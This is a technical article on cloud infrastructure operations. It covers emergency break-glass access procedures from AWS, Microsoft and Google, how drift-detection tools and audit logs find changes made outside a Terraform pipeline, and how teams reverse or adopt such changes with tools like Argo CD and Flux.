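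The administrator then signs in to the emergency account with a password and a code from a second device. She switches to the emergency role there, then to the matching role in the production account, and raises the limit. If each administrator has her own emergency user, CloudTrail records who signed in. The company can instead let the administrators share the account's root user, the owner identity with full access to the account, and keep its password in a digital vault. This leaves fewer credentials to manage, but an investigator has to check the vault's log to see who took out the password.

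AWS advises keeping the permissions narrow where possible. For example, an administrator who only has to repair the login configuration needs access to just the account that holds it. The emergency procedure applies until normal logins work again. The role sessions expire automatically, but the emergency user's password keeps working, so the company relies on alerts to catch any later misuse.

CloudTrail stores a record of all this in a separate logging account. A monitoring rule detects sign-ins and API calls by the emergency roles and notifies the security team if the incident system shows no emergency in progress.

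A different procedure applies if the company's identity provider still works but IAM Identity Center, the AWS service that connects it to the accounts, has failed. In AWS's *Emergency failover process*, an administrator switches on a direct connection from the provider to the emergency account. People who need access ask by email or Slack to join an operations group that is normally empty. Removing them from the group afterwards stops them from signing in that way again.

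After someone uses emergency access, Microsoft recommends first determining whether the use was a drill, a real emergency or misuse, and then reading the logs to see whether the person did only what the situation required.

In an organisation that uses infrastructure as code, somebody also has to decide whether to keep the new limit and, if so, open a pull request to add it to the code. The AWS and Microsoft procedures leave out this step. Until the code contains the new limit, the next Terraform plan will propose restoring the old one, perhaps while traffic is still high.

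### How the providers' advice differs

| | AWS | Microsoft | Barrett and colleagues, Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical emergency | Login service down or misconfigured | No administrator can sign in or activate a role | Authorisation system wrongly refuses access |
| Users | A few administrators, after approval | People authorised to use two or more emergency accounts | In general, only reliability engineers |
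| Permissions | Roles created in advance for chosen accounts | Global Administrator, permanently active | Bypass of the authorisation system |
| Alerts | On use outside a declared emergency | On every sign-in | Close monitoring of every use |
| Practice | Periodic | At least every 90 days | Regular |

Microsoft's emergency accounts always hold the highest role in Entra ID, its directory and login service. Microsoft also tells customers to exempt these accounts from any Conditional Access policy that could block a sign-in, such as one that requires an approved device.

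Organisations need emergency access because every check on normal access can fail. Microsoft describes an organisation in which administrators must activate their roles before using them, and activation needs approval. Nobody has named any approvers, so approval falls by default to the active administrators. None is active, so everyone is locked out. A permanently active account prevents this.

Emergency accounts need protections other than the usual ones. Microsoft recommends a physical security key or a certificate, fireproof safes in separate places, and a designated secure computer. The sign-in method should differ from the one administrators normally use, so that one fault can't disable both. Google also relies on physical protection. Its networks normally give a user no extra trust for being in a particular place, but its emergency network access works only from rooms with additional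 physical controls, which Barrett and colleagues call panic rooms.

AWS and Microsoft differ on whether emergency accounts should be shared. AWS recommends assigning each emergency user to one administrator. Microsoft normally recommends accounts that aren't tied to any individual, so that several people can reach the credentials. It accepts personal emergency accounts as an alternative and acknowledges that they improve accountability.

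Most of this advice is about people who can't log in, and much less of it covers a pipeline that has stopped working. AWS's *Best practice 4.4*, written for data analytics systems, does accept a pipeline problem as grounds for emergency access. AWS's general guidance describes it as misuse when engineers use the emergency process because direct changes are easier than the pipeline. So a slow pipeline alone shouldn't justify emergency access, though an engineer waiting behind a queue of runs during an outage may find it hard to decide whether the pipeline is slow or broken.

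### Overriding a rule inside the pipeline

An engineer blocked only by a failed policy check doesn't need emergency credentials. Someone with the right permission can override the failure in HCP Terraform. The run then continues as usual, and the code matches the deployed infrastructure afterwards. A change made with emergency credentials may have no plan, and a reviewer then has to reconstruct it from the audit log.

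Google's engineers send risky production commands through a proxy, a program that requires a colleague's approval before it runs them. According to Czapiński and Wolafka, an engineer who finds the approval service down can contact the team that runs it or ask to act alone, giving a reason. Asking to act alone should probably alert the security staff. If something else the proxy needs has failed, its operators can put it into an emergency mode in which, for example, it stores its audit logs locally. If the proxy itself is down, and only then, the engineer temporarily joins the groups that have direct access.

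Each step gives up one protection and keeps the others. A company can apply the same idea to its pipeline by letting a second person override a rule that blocks a legitimate change, and saving the emergency account for when the pipeline can't run. But Sentinel's hard-mandatory level allows no override, so an engineer with an urgent and legitimate exception must either get the rule changed or bypass the pipeline.

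### Google's Zero Touch Prod

The proxy belongs to a Google project called Zero Touch Prod, or Zero Touch Production. Its rule is that every production change must be made by automation, validated beforehand by software, or made through an audited mechanism for emergency access, known as break-glass. An engineer who uses emergency access properly is therefore following the rule.

In an example Google describes, an engineer stops a program running on Borg, the company's system for managing work across its data centres, by typing her usual command with a proxy's address in front. The proxy logs the request, checks that she belongs to the administrators' group, waits for one of the group's leads to approve, runs the command and sends back the output. Google's servers refuse direct connections except in emergencies.

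Google lists several drawbacks of the proxy. It can fail and block everyone, its access policy can contain errors, an attacker could try to take it over, and engineers may resist using it. Google runs several copies in case one fails, and it promises engineers emergency access to reduce their resistance.

Beekley and Bird say engineers should use the emergency route only when four conditions all hold: an incident needs an immediate change, the tools can't make it or aren't working, the system for getting a colleague's approval is also down, and the engineer is someone who should have access to that resource anyway. Afterwards, a central team asks the engineer to explain why she used it. Beekley and Bird's team practises the procedure regularly because people get worse at things they rarely do.

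Google estimated from its post-mortems, the analyses engineers write after an incident, that Zero Touch Prod could have prevented or softened about 13% of outages. Czapiński and Wolafka explain that Google set criteria for the relevant kinds of outage, applied them to a sample of post-mortems and extrapolated to the rest. Their slides give the 13% as a share of outages "in scope", while the later book gives it as a share of all the outages Google evaluated. If "in scope" means only the outages that such a project could affect, the share of all outages is smaller.

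Neither version gives the number of post-mortems or distinguishes between preventing an outage and making one less severe. The estimate also appears to leave out any outages the new controls might cause or prolong. Czapiński and Wolafka say the savings were significantly higher than the cost of adoption, but they give no amounts. Even by Google's estimate, about seven in eight of the outages would have happened much as they did.

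### Does emergency access become routine?

There seem to be no published figures on how often organisations use emergency ("break-glass") access to their cloud infrastructure. Barrett and colleagues warn that break-glass use can become "an everyday occurrence" without a culture of careful auditing, while Beekley and Bird call it "incredibly rare" at Google. Neither source gives a count. *The Path to Zero-Touch Production*, a conference talk, says that engineers commonly access production directly every day, even at companies with strong security programmes, but this covers every kind of direct access, not just emergency access.

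Hospitals' electronic record systems restrict which staff may open which patients' records, but let staff override a refusal when care requires it. Norway has two ways to do this, according to Hystad's (2014) master's thesis on access to patient records, *Tilgangsstyring av elektronisk pasientjournal*. A general exception covers legitimate needs that nobody foresaw when writing the rules, and the user typically picks a reason from a list. Emergency access is for true emergencies. The user usually has to give a reason and re-enter a password, and national guidance requires the hospital to follow up every use as a deviation.

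Hystad reports a 2009 study by Røstad of eight hospitals in central Norway. In one month, staff used emergency access 67 times and the general exception 54,096 times, which was 17% of all the times they opened a record.

Rostad and Edsberg (2006), in *A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems*, had already examined one hospital system's logs and found exceptions too frequent and widespread to be considered exceptional. The logs were too large, and many of the stated reasons too uninformative, for anyone to feasibly check for misuse. Hystad describes a project at Rikshospitalet in Oslo in which a third of the heaviest users didn't choose their reason deliberately. Of 17 frequent users interviewed about the exception, about half found it irritating and the other half said you get used to it.

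Other hospital figures need careful reading because the same term can cover different mechanisms. *Artificial Intelligence–Based Framework for Analyzing Health Care Staff Security Practice* treats "self-authorization" as a form of emergency access and cites a Norwegian study in which staff used it to open about half of 100,000 patient records. The term probably refers to the general exception, and the figure is a share of records, not of openings. According to the American Medical Association, "break-the-glass" in the United States can mean an extra privacy step on selected records, such as those of the hospital's own employees. A high break-the-glass count might only show that the hospital had put this step on many records.

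The 17% figure doesn't carry over to cloud infrastructure. Hospital staff can't always predict which patient they will treat next, and neither can the people who write the access rules. An engineer who needs a different address range can nearly always send the change through the pipeline if she has time. Hospitals also have different priorities. *Access Control in Healthcare Information Systems* (2009) says that access to information comes before privacy in a medical crisis. Most of the hospital exceptions let someone read a record, whereas an engineer with emergency access can take down a service.

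Staff used the easier of the two Norwegian mechanisms about 800 times as often as the demanding one, and they used it for ordinary work. A cloud team that lets engineers give themselves write access by choosing "incident" from a menu should expect similarly frequent, routine use.

The demanding procedure was probably used only 67 times in part because hospital staff had an easier alternative. Without it, some of the 54,096 cases would presumably have gone through the emergency procedure. A company with a slow pipeline, a sealed emergency account and nothing in between has no such alternative, so its engineers may use the emergency account more often than it planned.

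A team that rarely uses emergency access can review every use, which the hospitals couldn't. Barrett and colleagues suggest going through the past week's uses at the team meeting. Teammates know the work well enough to notice someone repeatedly opening a resource they don't need. If the same kind of emergency recurs, the team can also see which tool is missing. Google attaches a ticket or bug number to audit records rather than relying on free text, so a program can check the stated reason. Larger logs need automatic screening before people review them. At Oslo University Hospital, software scored about 7.3 million record openings and flagged 150 as especially unusual. Managers followed up 29.

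### What strict access costs

Close scrutiny can also discourage people from using access when they should. In a Norwegian survey that Hystad cites, 5.1% of respondents had at least once avoided reading information they ought to have read, because the log would show it. In another, 14.7% agreed at least slightly that the thought of the log had stopped them from reading such information. An engineer who expects to be questioned closely may likewise wait too long to use emergency access during an outage.

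Peer approval, which Google ranks just above emergency access, avoids much of this trouble. In Beekley and Bird's example, an engineer who needs to route traffic away from a failing region gets a colleague's approval in about a minute. Barrett and colleagues recommend peer approval for incidents because it avoids the wait for version control and code review without giving one person broad power.

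Approval by a second person works only if that person can refuse. Barrett and colleagues mention the engineer who has to judge a request while the manager making it stands over the desk. They suggest letting the engineer complain to the security team afterwards, or independently auditing a share of approvals. A small company with one engineer on call overnight has no second person available unless it wakes somebody.

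Letting every engineer keep write access for emergencies avoids these delays, but then the rule about port 22 applies only to those who choose to use the pipeline. The engineer who opened the port was handling a production incident, so a policy of "direct changes during incidents only" would have allowed her change. Requiring a colleague to approve the exact change might have stopped her, or at least led to a narrower address range.

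Even a well-designed pipeline can't repair all its own failures. If somebody removes the pipeline role's write permission, for example, the pipeline can't apply the change that would restore it. Someone with emergency credentials has to apply the change instead, but she can keep some of the usual checks. She can run Terraform from her laptop on the reviewed files, test the plan with OPA and have a colleague read it before she applies it. She needs the state file to do this, and if the company keeps it in the hosted service that runs the pipeline and that service is down, she may have to make the change in the console and add it to the code later.

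## How do drift-detection tools work, and what do they miss?

An engineer who raises a limit in the console during an outage may forget to copy the new limit into the code afterwards, and the engineer who opened port 22 may want to hide the change. In both cases someone else has to discover it.

Drift-detection tools can compare known resources with the code, list everything in the cloud account, or search the provider's audit log for changes that didn't come from the pipeline. Some products combine these methods. The methods find different things, with delays ranging from a few minutes to a day or more.

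### Comparing live settings with the code

The simplest way to detect drift is to run a Terraform plan on a schedule without applying it. Terraform needs the code, the state file and permission to read the cloud account. If the plan would restore a security group's old address range, somebody has probably changed the range since the last run.

A change listed in a plan may not be drift, because the plan also lists code edits that nobody has applied yet. A refresh-only plan leaves these edits out by comparing the live settings with the state file alone. Pulumi has a similar preview, which its *Day 2 Operations* recommends as a first check on a production system.

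HCP Terraform runs scheduled comparisons as part of what HashiCorp calls health assessments. According to HashiCorp's *Health*, workspaces in local execution mode don't get these assessments. Assessments also stop if the latest run in a workspace failed, or if somebody cancelled or discarded it, and they resume only after a successful run.

This condition could have kept the scheduled check from detecting that port 22 was open. The engineer's plan failed the policy test, which stopped her run. If she or a colleague then discarded the run, HCP Terraform would have suspended the check on that workspace just as she turned to the console to open the port. The check would have resumed after the next successful apply, but that apply would itself have closed the port.

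A team that applies changes several times a day may also miss assessments, or never get one, because HCP Terraform counts the interval from the last apply or assessment, whichever is more recent, and a new run cancels an assessment in progress. Every ordinary run still begins with a plan that shows the same drift, but the drift appears among the changes the team intended to make. If the workspace applies plans automatically, Terraform may undo the drift before anyone has read about it.

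Spacelift's product works similarly. According to Spacelift's *How do I manage drift detection?*, it skips the drift check while another run is in progress or waiting for confirmation. If a reviewer leaves a run unconfirmed on Friday evening, Spacelift doesn't check that infrastructure for drift until someone deals with the run. Customers can also cap how many checks run at once, because checks use the same machines as ordinary deployments, and Spacelift skips any check over the cap.

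Even a drift check that runs on time covers only the resources in the state file. In HashiCorp's tutorial, for example, it misses the security group for port 8080 that the reader creates from the command line. A check can also miss changes to settings that the code doesn't specify.

*Inconsistent Drift Detection for SQS redrive_policy*, a post on HashiCorp's forum, describes an AWS message queue with a rule that moved failed messages to a second queue. The poster imported the first queue into Terraform without declaring the rule in the code, and expected the next plan to propose removing it. Terraform reported no changes. If somebody later redirected the failed messages to a different queue, the plan would still be empty. The poster adds that Terraform does report an undeclared setting of DynamoDB, an AWS database, so engineers can't assume that it treats all undeclared settings alike.

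Terraform reads each provider's resources through a plug-in, so its drift detection depends heavily on what the plug-in records. HashiCorp's *Detecting Drift* tells developers to make their plug-ins record every attribute of a resource on each read. If a developer forgets one, Terraform has no live value to compare with the code.

AWS's *Detect unmanaged configuration changes to stacks and resources with drift detection* lists similar gaps in CloudFormation, Amazon's own tool. CloudFormation compares only the properties that the customer set explicitly. It can't compare passwords, which AWS never returns, or the source code of Lambda functions (small programs that AWS runs on demand). CloudFormation manages resources in groups called stacks, which can contain other stacks, and each nested stack needs its own check.

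The most misleading case involves resource types that CloudFormation can't check for drift. It marks each of these resources "NOT_CHECKED", but it marks a stack that contains only such resources "IN_SYNC". A stack that CloudFormation has checked and found free of drift gets the same status, so someone looking at a dashboard of stacks would have no reason to look further.

### Listing everything in the account

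An account scan starts from the resources in the provider account instead of Terraform's list. The scanner calls the provider's API for each type of resource in each region, reads the settings of each resource it finds and stores them in a common format. It can then match this inventory against the organisation's state files.

Firefly labels each resource according to the result. Besides "drifted" and "unmanaged", the labels include "codified", for resources that the code fully manages, and "ghost", for resources that remain only in the state file because somebody deleted them outside the pipeline. Firefly labels a resource "undetermined" when the data are incomplete or it doesn't support the resource type.

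This method would find HashiCorp's port 8080 group, but somebody would still have to notice it. At the hypothetical company, they would have to spot it among 600 other unmanaged resources. A useful tool therefore also has to compare each scan with the previous one or test unmanaged resources against security rules.

Yang and colleagues warn that keeping an inventory current means constantly calling the provider's API across all regions and resource types, which can exceed the provider's rate limits and delays detection. A hypothetical company with 50 accounts, 20 regions and 100 resource types would need 100,000 calls just to list its resources, before reading any of their settings. Spreading that scan over 12 hours would take a little over two calls a second, while repeating it every five minutes would take about 333 a second.

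Vendors reduce the number of calls their scanners make in different ways. The scanner described in Palo Alto Networks' *Discovery Engine* has no cap on its calls, but it runs full scans only at long intervals. When a call fails, it retries up to three times within 90 seconds. Rapid7's *Harvesting Strategies* describes a scanner that adjusts to what an account contains. If an account has no servers, the scanner looks for them only once every 24 hours. This reduces calls, but a new server needs quick attention if the account isn't supposed to contain any.

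Scanning a single account can be quick. Elastic's *Cloud Security Posture Management FAQ* says that fetching and evaluating the resources of a newly added account can take up to ten minutes. In such a product, nearly all the delay in detecting drift comes from the wait between scans.

Teams can also look for unmanaged resources without buying a scanner. Scalr, another vendor, suggests having the code tag everything it creates with "ManagedBy" and then searching the provider for resources that lack the tag. In AWS this takes two searches, because the tagging API never returns a resource that has never had a tag. The method misses an unmanaged resource if somebody copied the tag to it along with another resource's settings.

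Terraform can now also search for unmanaged resources. HashiCorp's *Import existing resources in bulk* explains how to write queries that find these resources and generate code for them. An engineer has to write and run the queries separately, so an ordinary scheduled plan still misses unmanaged resources.

An inventory lists current settings but generally not how they came about. If a security group was closed yesterday and is open today, the scan shows that it changed in between. To learn who opened it, an investigator needs the audit log.

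### Searching the audit log

The audit log contains the calls themselves. A monitoring program sorts them by origin as they arrive, using the same method as for measuring a bypass rate, and raises an alert about some or all of the changes made outside the pipeline. The alert can include the caller, the action and the time.

Only the cloud audit log reliably shows that somebody opened a port and closed it again between two scans. It also records the change when an engineer applies an edited file from her laptop and then commits it, which a scan would miss because the code and the cloud match.

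The raw events need processing before a person can use them. According to AWS's *CloudTrail concepts*, CloudTrail's files are not an ordered trace of API calls. Yang and colleagues had to handle this when they built a system that turns log events into code changes. Their program discards reads and keeps only the final success from a series of retries. A language model then labels each remaining call as a create, delete, update, attach or detach, because call names can be misleading. For instance, "AuthorizeSecurityGroupIngress" sounds like it grants someone a permission, but it changes the rules of an existing security group.

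The program next groups the calls by resource and reduces each group to its lasting effect. If somebody attached a storage volume to a server and later detached it, the two calls cancel out. That makes sense for a system that updates code, since the code needs no update. But a security team would want to see both calls, because someone could have attached a volume of customer data to her own server, copied the data and detached the volume. An alert on such calls therefore has to run before this step.

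All of this depends on the events arriving. According to AWS's *Working with CloudTrail log files*, a trail is the configuration that sets which events CloudTrail delivers and where, and events that don't match it are not delivered. A trail can cover management events, such as creating a server, and leave out data events, such as deleting a file from a storage bucket. If the destination is unreachable, CloudTrail keeps trying to deliver the files for 30 days. During that time, the security team can't tell missing logs from an absence of suspicious events, so it should have an alarm for when a log stops arriving.

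Attribution can also fail. A filter that ignores all calls made under the pipeline's role will miss calls made with a copy of the pipeline's key. False alarms are probably the more common error in organisations with many automated services, because an autoscaler or a certificate service makes legitimate calls outside the pipeline, and each call raises an alert until somebody adds an exception.

A log event also doesn't show whether the new setting agrees with the code. Several products therefore use log events to trigger a comparison. Palo Alto Networks' scanner immediately rereads a resource when an event reports a change to it, for certain resource types that include virtual machines on AWS and Google Cloud. Firefly refreshes its inventory from log events in a similar way. The comparison then happens soon after the change and requires few extra calls.

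Changes inside a server can escape all three methods. HashiCorp notes that Terraform won't detect software installed on a virtual machine. An engineer who logs in over SSH and edits a configuration file makes no call to the cloud API, so the provider's inventory and audit log don't record the edit either.

### How long a change goes unnoticed

The vendors' documentation gives very different delays for the three methods.

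| Product | Method | Interval or delay |
|---|---|---|
| HCP Terraform (HashiCorp) | Scheduled plan | 24 hours in HashiCorp's example |
| Spacelift | Scheduled plan | Hourly suggested for production, daily or less often for stable systems |
| Cortex Cloud (Palo Alto Networks) | Account scan | 12 hours |
| Firefly | Account scan | Up to 8 hours, or near real time with log events |
| Pulumi | Account scan | 12 hours, daily or never (the default) |
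| Elastic | Account scan | 24 hours |
| CloudTrail (AWS) | Audit log | About 5 minutes on average, not guaranteed |
| Azure activity log (Microsoft) | Audit log | 3 to 20 minutes |

If a tool scans every T hours and changes happen at random times between scans, a lasting change waits T/2 hours on average for the next scan, and at most T hours. With a daily scan, the average wait is 12 hours, or 144 times CloudTrail's five minutes.

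A scan can miss a short-lived change. If scans run every T hours and somebody reverses a change after d hours, where d is less than T, the chance that a scan falls within those d hours is d/T. Daily scans have a 3/24, or 12.5%, chance of catching a port that is open for three hours, so they miss it 87.5% of the time. Scanning every 12 hours lowers the miss rate to 75%, and every eight hours to 62.5%. Scans catch every such opening only if they run at least every three hours.

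Daily scans are more likely to detect a change that someone makes repeatedly. If an engineer opens the port for three hours on ten separate occasions, the chance that at least one scan finds it open is 1 − 0.875^10, or about 74%.

These figures assume random timing. If the scan runs at two every morning and the engineer opens the port from ten until one, the scan will miss it every time. Someone who knows the schedule can deliberately avoid the scan. Even with random timing, if a tool randomly skips one daily scan in five, the chance of catching a single three-hour opening falls from 12.5% to 10%.

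A daily scan is quick enough for finding some problems, such as wasted spending. Pulumi describes an unnamed organisation that was spending $15,000 a month on resources that weren't supposed to exist, and found them in its first week of drift detection. The waste had gone on for months, so another 12 hours hardly mattered. But a daily scan is too slow for catching an SSH port open to the internet.

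Log delays vary as well. In *How fast is CloudTrail today?*, Cox (2023) measured them over one week in the accounts of his employer, the security company Tracebit. He compared the time of each event with the time CloudTrail wrote the file containing it. The average delay was about two and a half minutes, and 99% of events arrived within just over five minutes. Fewer than one in 3,000 took longer than ten minutes, but the slowest took over 16 hours. Cox found nothing about the late events that explained the delay.

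In the company's busiest region the average delay was 2 minutes 44 seconds, while in a nearly idle region almost every event took five minutes. Cox attributes this to CloudTrail starting a five-minute timer at the first event, then delivering that event together with any others that arrive in that time. He points out that someone wanting to delay detection would choose a little-used region. They would gain only two or three minutes, but that could be enough for a script. His data come from one company, so delays elsewhere could differ.

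### Too many alerts

Detecting a change quickly is of little use if the alert goes unread among hundreds of others. Some drift comes from systems working as intended. Spacelift's *Drift detection* gives the example of a load balancer that accepts traffic only from the addresses of Cloudflare, a company that relays web traffic for its customers. Terraform looks up the current addresses each time it runs, so when Cloudflare changes them, the next plan reports drift even though nobody has touched the load balancer.

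In *Demo*, Bhagvanthakur (2026) presents tfdrift, an open-source program that runs Terraform's comparison and sorts the results by severity. It rates changes to network rules, access permissions and encryption key policies as critical, and changes to server sizes, database versions and storage encryption as high. Changes to tags and descriptions are low, and anything that matches no rule is medium. Each rule is a simple pattern that combines a resource type with a setting name, so an operations engineer can edit the rules in a text file. A separate file lists changes to ignore, such as changes to the number of servers in an autoscaling group.

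Bhagvanthakur tested the program in an AWS test environment with more than 150 workspaces and 847 resources. He introduced 62 changes, of which 8 affected security, 11 were operational, 9 altered metadata and 34 came from autoscaling.

| Method | Alerts | Security changes kept |
|---|---|---|
| Plain Terraform plan | 62 | 8 of 8 |
| High and critical only | 17 | 7 of 8 |
| High and critical only, with ignore rules | 12 | 7 of 8 |

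Filtering by severity cut the alerts by 73% and kept seven of the eight security changes. It dropped a new runtime version for a Lambda function, which the program had rated medium. Seven out of eight is 87.5%, although the paper reports 94%. Neither percentage is reliable with so few cases, since a 95% confidence interval for seven out of eight runs from about 47% to nearly 100%. Bhagvanthakur calls the result directional.

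The size of the reduction depends on the mix of changes he chose. Autoscaling accounted for 34 of the 62 alerts, so a rule that ignored autoscaling would have cut the total to 28 without hiding any security changes. Severity filtering then removes another 16, but the team would miss the Lambda change. A team with little autoscaling would see a much smaller reduction. A cautious team might start with the ignore rules and see whether it can handle the remaining alerts.

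The patterns also don't account for a setting's value. Narrowing a security group from the whole internet to one office gets the same critical rating as opening it to the whole internet, because both change the same setting. Bhagvanthakur lists value-based rules as future work.

His most useful finding for practitioners may be how often scans failed. At first, 80% of the workspaces failed to scan because the program couldn't find the files containing their variables. After he changed it to look for these files, 15% still failed, which was more than 20 workspaces. The plain plan found all 62 changes, so none of them can have been in a workspace that failed when he ran the test. In a real company, some changes would be in failing workspaces, and the scan would miss them. Waiting for the next scan wouldn't help, because a workspace with a missing file fails every time.

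### When the checking tools are wrong

A drift detector can also receive a wrong answer that looks correct. *RIVA* (Abuzakuk, Crijns and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a tool that tests whether a server is reachable. The tool looks up the server's address in a fixed list and sends a signal there. If somebody has reassigned the addresses, a different machine receives the signal and replies, and the tool reports that the original server is reachable.

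The RIVA system uses two AI agents built on a language model. One agent, the verifier, reads the infrastructure code and picks a property to check, such as whether a server is reachable. The other writes and runs a command to check it, then records the command, the result and an interpretation in a shared history. If it checks the same property again, it must use a different tool. The verifier may reach a conclusion only after K different checks, where the user sets K.

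Two drift-detection tools are unlikely to be wrong in the same way if their errors are independent. If each were wrong 5% of the time, for example, both would be wrong only 0.25% of the time. Tools that call the same cloud API aren't independent, because an outage could make both wrong.

The researchers tested RIVA on AIOpsLab, a Microsoft Research benchmark that deploys applications, introduces faults and asks an agent to detect, locate or explain them. To imitate a faulty tool, they made either the tool that fetches logs or the one that fetches performance metrics return nothing. They compared RIVA with a single agent that alternates between reasoning and using tools. Both used gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from 2025 that is well behind today's best.

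| Agent | All tools correct | Logs tool faulty | Metrics tool faulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 28.0% | 25.9% | 28.6% |
| RIVA, K = 1 | 27.7% | 24.8% | 29.0% |
| RIVA, K = 2 | 43.8% | 46.7% | 53.3% |
| RIVA, K = 3 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Averaged over the two faults, requiring two checks raised the success rate from 27.3% to 50.0%. The second check seems to matter more than dividing the work between two agents, to which Abuzakuk and colleagues attribute most of the gain with correct tools. In their own results, when only one check is required (K = 1), RIVA still divides the work but does no better than the single agent.

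Three checks would in principle be even better than two, because two can disagree and leave the verifier without a majority. But the benchmark didn't offer three different ways to check the same thing, so the agents kept looking until they ran out of steps. The researchers suggest letting the system continue with lower confidence instead.

Oddly, RIVA scored higher with a faulty tool than when all its tools worked. The single agent also did better on tasks that only involve detecting whether something is wrong, where its success rate rose from 50% to 62.5% when the logs were empty. The researchers think the long logs had been distracting it. Chance may also have played a part, since they ran each task only five times.

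None of the tasks involved comparing Terraform code with a cloud account, and the researchers call the benchmark too restrictive for a full test. A system that fails half its tasks can't replace a scheduled Terraform plan, but it might supplement one by checking what a plan doesn't, such as whether a server responds. A newer model would probably do better.

### Changes that no alert can reverse

All these tools detect a change only after the provider has made it. In its tutorial on health assessments, HashiCorp writes that "Terraform cannot prevent these changes". Faster detection still limits harm that grows with time. If a team closes an exposed port as soon as it gets the alert, switching from daily scans to audit-log monitoring cuts the average exposure from about 12 hours to a few minutes.

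A deletion causes harm immediately. If a script deletes one database a minute and the first log event arrives after five minutes, about five databases are gone before anyone can react. The alert might give the team time to save the sixth, and the team can use it to see which backups to restore. If the script has also deleted the backups, the team can see exactly what it lost and who deleted it, but can't recover the data.

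## What should be done with a change once it is found?

A team that finds a change made outside the pipeline can reverse it, adopt it by writing it into the code, or accept it by leaving it in place and telling the tools to ignore it. HashiCorp recommends reversing changes the team doesn't want and adopting the ones it does. If the team does nothing, the next pipeline run may reverse the change.

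### How an ordinary deployment undoes an emergency fix

AWS's *Safely Handle Configuration Drift with CloudFormation Drift-Aware Change Sets* gives the example of a Lambda function whose CloudFormation template, the file that describes a stack, sets its memory to 128 MB. During an outage, an engineer raises the memory to 512 MB in the console. Later, another developer who doesn't know about the fix changes the template to 256 MB and deploys it. CloudFormation then halves the function's memory, and the outage may return.

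A careful reviewer could easily approve this deployment. CloudFormation's ordinary preview, called a change set, compares the new template only with the previous one, so it shows the memory doubling from 128 to 256 MB.

In November 2025, AWS (2025) introduced drift-aware change sets, which also read the live setting. The developer would see that the setting is about to change from 512 MB to 256 MB. She could then cancel, put 512 in the template and create a new change set, which would update CloudFormation's records without changing the function.

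According to AWS's *Using drift-aware change sets*, the new preview falls back to comparing templates for 27 resource types that otherwise support drift detection. One of them is the IAM OIDC provider, which GitHub Actions needs to get temporary AWS credentials.

If someone fixes a problem by raising a function's memory from 128 MB to 512 MB outside the pipeline, and the code still sets it to 128 MB, Terraform will propose undoing the fix. This happens even on a run meant only to change a tag. The plan will show the reduction, so a reviewer who reads all of it can catch this, unless the workspace applies plans automatically.

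An ordinary CloudFormation update leaves a setting alone if its value in the template hasn't changed. In one AWS example, a developer opens port 22 to her own address for debugging and forgets to close it. An ordinary change set made from the same template shows no changes, so the port stays open. Forgotten changes therefore tend to last longer in CloudFormation, whether they are useful fixes or security holes.

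Engineers can also think they have kept a change when they haven't. Terraform's refresh-only apply copies the live settings into the state file but doesn't edit the code, so, as HashiCorp warns, the next ordinary run would still try to revert the change. Pulumi's guide could lead readers to the same mistake because a comment in its sample commands labels a refresh "Accept the change", though the text below correctly adds that accepting a change means updating the code.

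### When reversal is not a clean undo

Applying the old code restores the old settings, but not always the data. In a third AWS example, an operator accidentally deletes a storage bucket that holds access logs. A drift-aware change set recreates the bucket with its original configuration but doesn't recover the logs.

Reversing a change can also undo another team's approved work. In AWS, one stack can attach a permission policy to a role that a different stack defines. A drift-aware change set for the role's stack treats the attachment as drift and can remove it, even if the other team deployed it through its own pipeline.

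The software company GitLab checks daily whether its Terraform code matches its infrastructure, and its *Terraform Broken Main* tells engineers what to do when the two differ. If someone merged a change but never applied it, the engineers review recent pipeline runs and, when in doubt, revert the merge. If the drift is temporary and harmless, such as a login key added by a Google command-line tool, they run the pipeline to overwrite it. If someone made a change that was meant to be temporary, the engineers first find out who made it.

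### Tools that reverse changes continuously

Some teams use a continuously running program to reverse these changes. The best-known examples, Argo CD and Flux, work with Kubernetes, an open-source system that runs programs in containers across a cluster of machines. Engineers write text files describing what the cluster should run and store them in Git, the version control system most software teams use. A program called a controller, which usually runs inside the cluster, keeps the cluster matching the files.

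At each interval, Flux fetches the files and checks whether applying them would change anything in the cluster. If so, it applies them. The team sets the interval, and Flux's recommended minimum is 60 seconds.

Argo CD checks Git every three minutes by default. According to its *Automated Sync Policy*, a live edit doesn't trigger a correction unless the team turns on an option called self-heal, which waits five seconds by default before trying again. The project warns that even with self-heal off, if an application draws on several sources, a change in one of them can trigger a correction that also overwrites live edits.

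The arrangement reduces the number of powerful credentials, because the deployment pipeline only commits files to Git and needs no direct access to Argo CD. It also makes quick repairs harder. Fyber (2026), an advertising technology company, tested what would happen if an engineer changed a program's version by hand during an incident, and Argo CD restored the old version within ten seconds.

Fyber then tried its recommended procedure, which starts with switching off automatic correction. The command reported success, but about three seconds later another controller, which manages Argo CD's own settings, switched correction back on. The team was lucky to learn this in a test, and had to reconfigure that controller before correction would stay off.

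GitLab's *Incident Response* warns that Flux can also undo improvised fixes and so prevent engineers from containing an incident. GitLab's engineers therefore suspend Flux for the affected service, make the fix and then resume Flux. Other controllers, including one that adjusts memory, keep running and may still interfere.

Resuming the controller is also risky because it removes any fix that nobody has copied into Git. Fyber uses this behavior to roll back changes to memory or the number of copies. This rollback doesn't work for storage volumes, which can grow but not shrink, so going back to a smaller one means creating a new volume and moving the data. If nobody resumes the controller, the service stays unprotected against later edits. An alert for any suspension older than a day would catch that.

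### When a controller makes things worse

A controller can cause an incident when another program manages the same setting. Flux's *Selective drift correction with ignore rules* (2026) describes a small cluster whose files specified many more copies of a program than it needed. An autoscaler had reduced the number. Every time Flux ran, it raised the number again, which exceeded the cluster's capacity, so a second autoscaler added a machine. The first autoscaler then removed the extra copies, and the second removed the idle machine. The company treated this as a serious incident.

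Red Hat's *Failure creating minimum HPA replicas via Argo CD in RHOCP 4* describes a similar loop. An autoscaler was set to keep at least two copies of a program running, but Argo CD kept resetting the number to one, so the cluster continually created and terminated copies.

A controller will also carry out a mistaken commit. *How I took down prod*, by blendedlabs, describes a June 2026 commit that was meant to remove a duplicate entry but removed the root of the whole Flux configuration. Flux applied the commit as designed, and the services disappeared from the control plane, the part of Kubernetes that manages them. Only a check before the merge could have stopped the commit. The Git history helped with the recovery because it showed what the cluster should contain.

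### Accepting a difference

Having the deployment tool ignore the setting that the autoscaler controls is a better way to resolve the conflict with the autoscaler than choosing one number. Since August 2026, Flux users have been able to list individual settings for Flux to ignore while it continues to correct the rest. Previously they had to exclude the whole resource or turn off correction for everything in the same group. Terraform and Pulumi have similar options.

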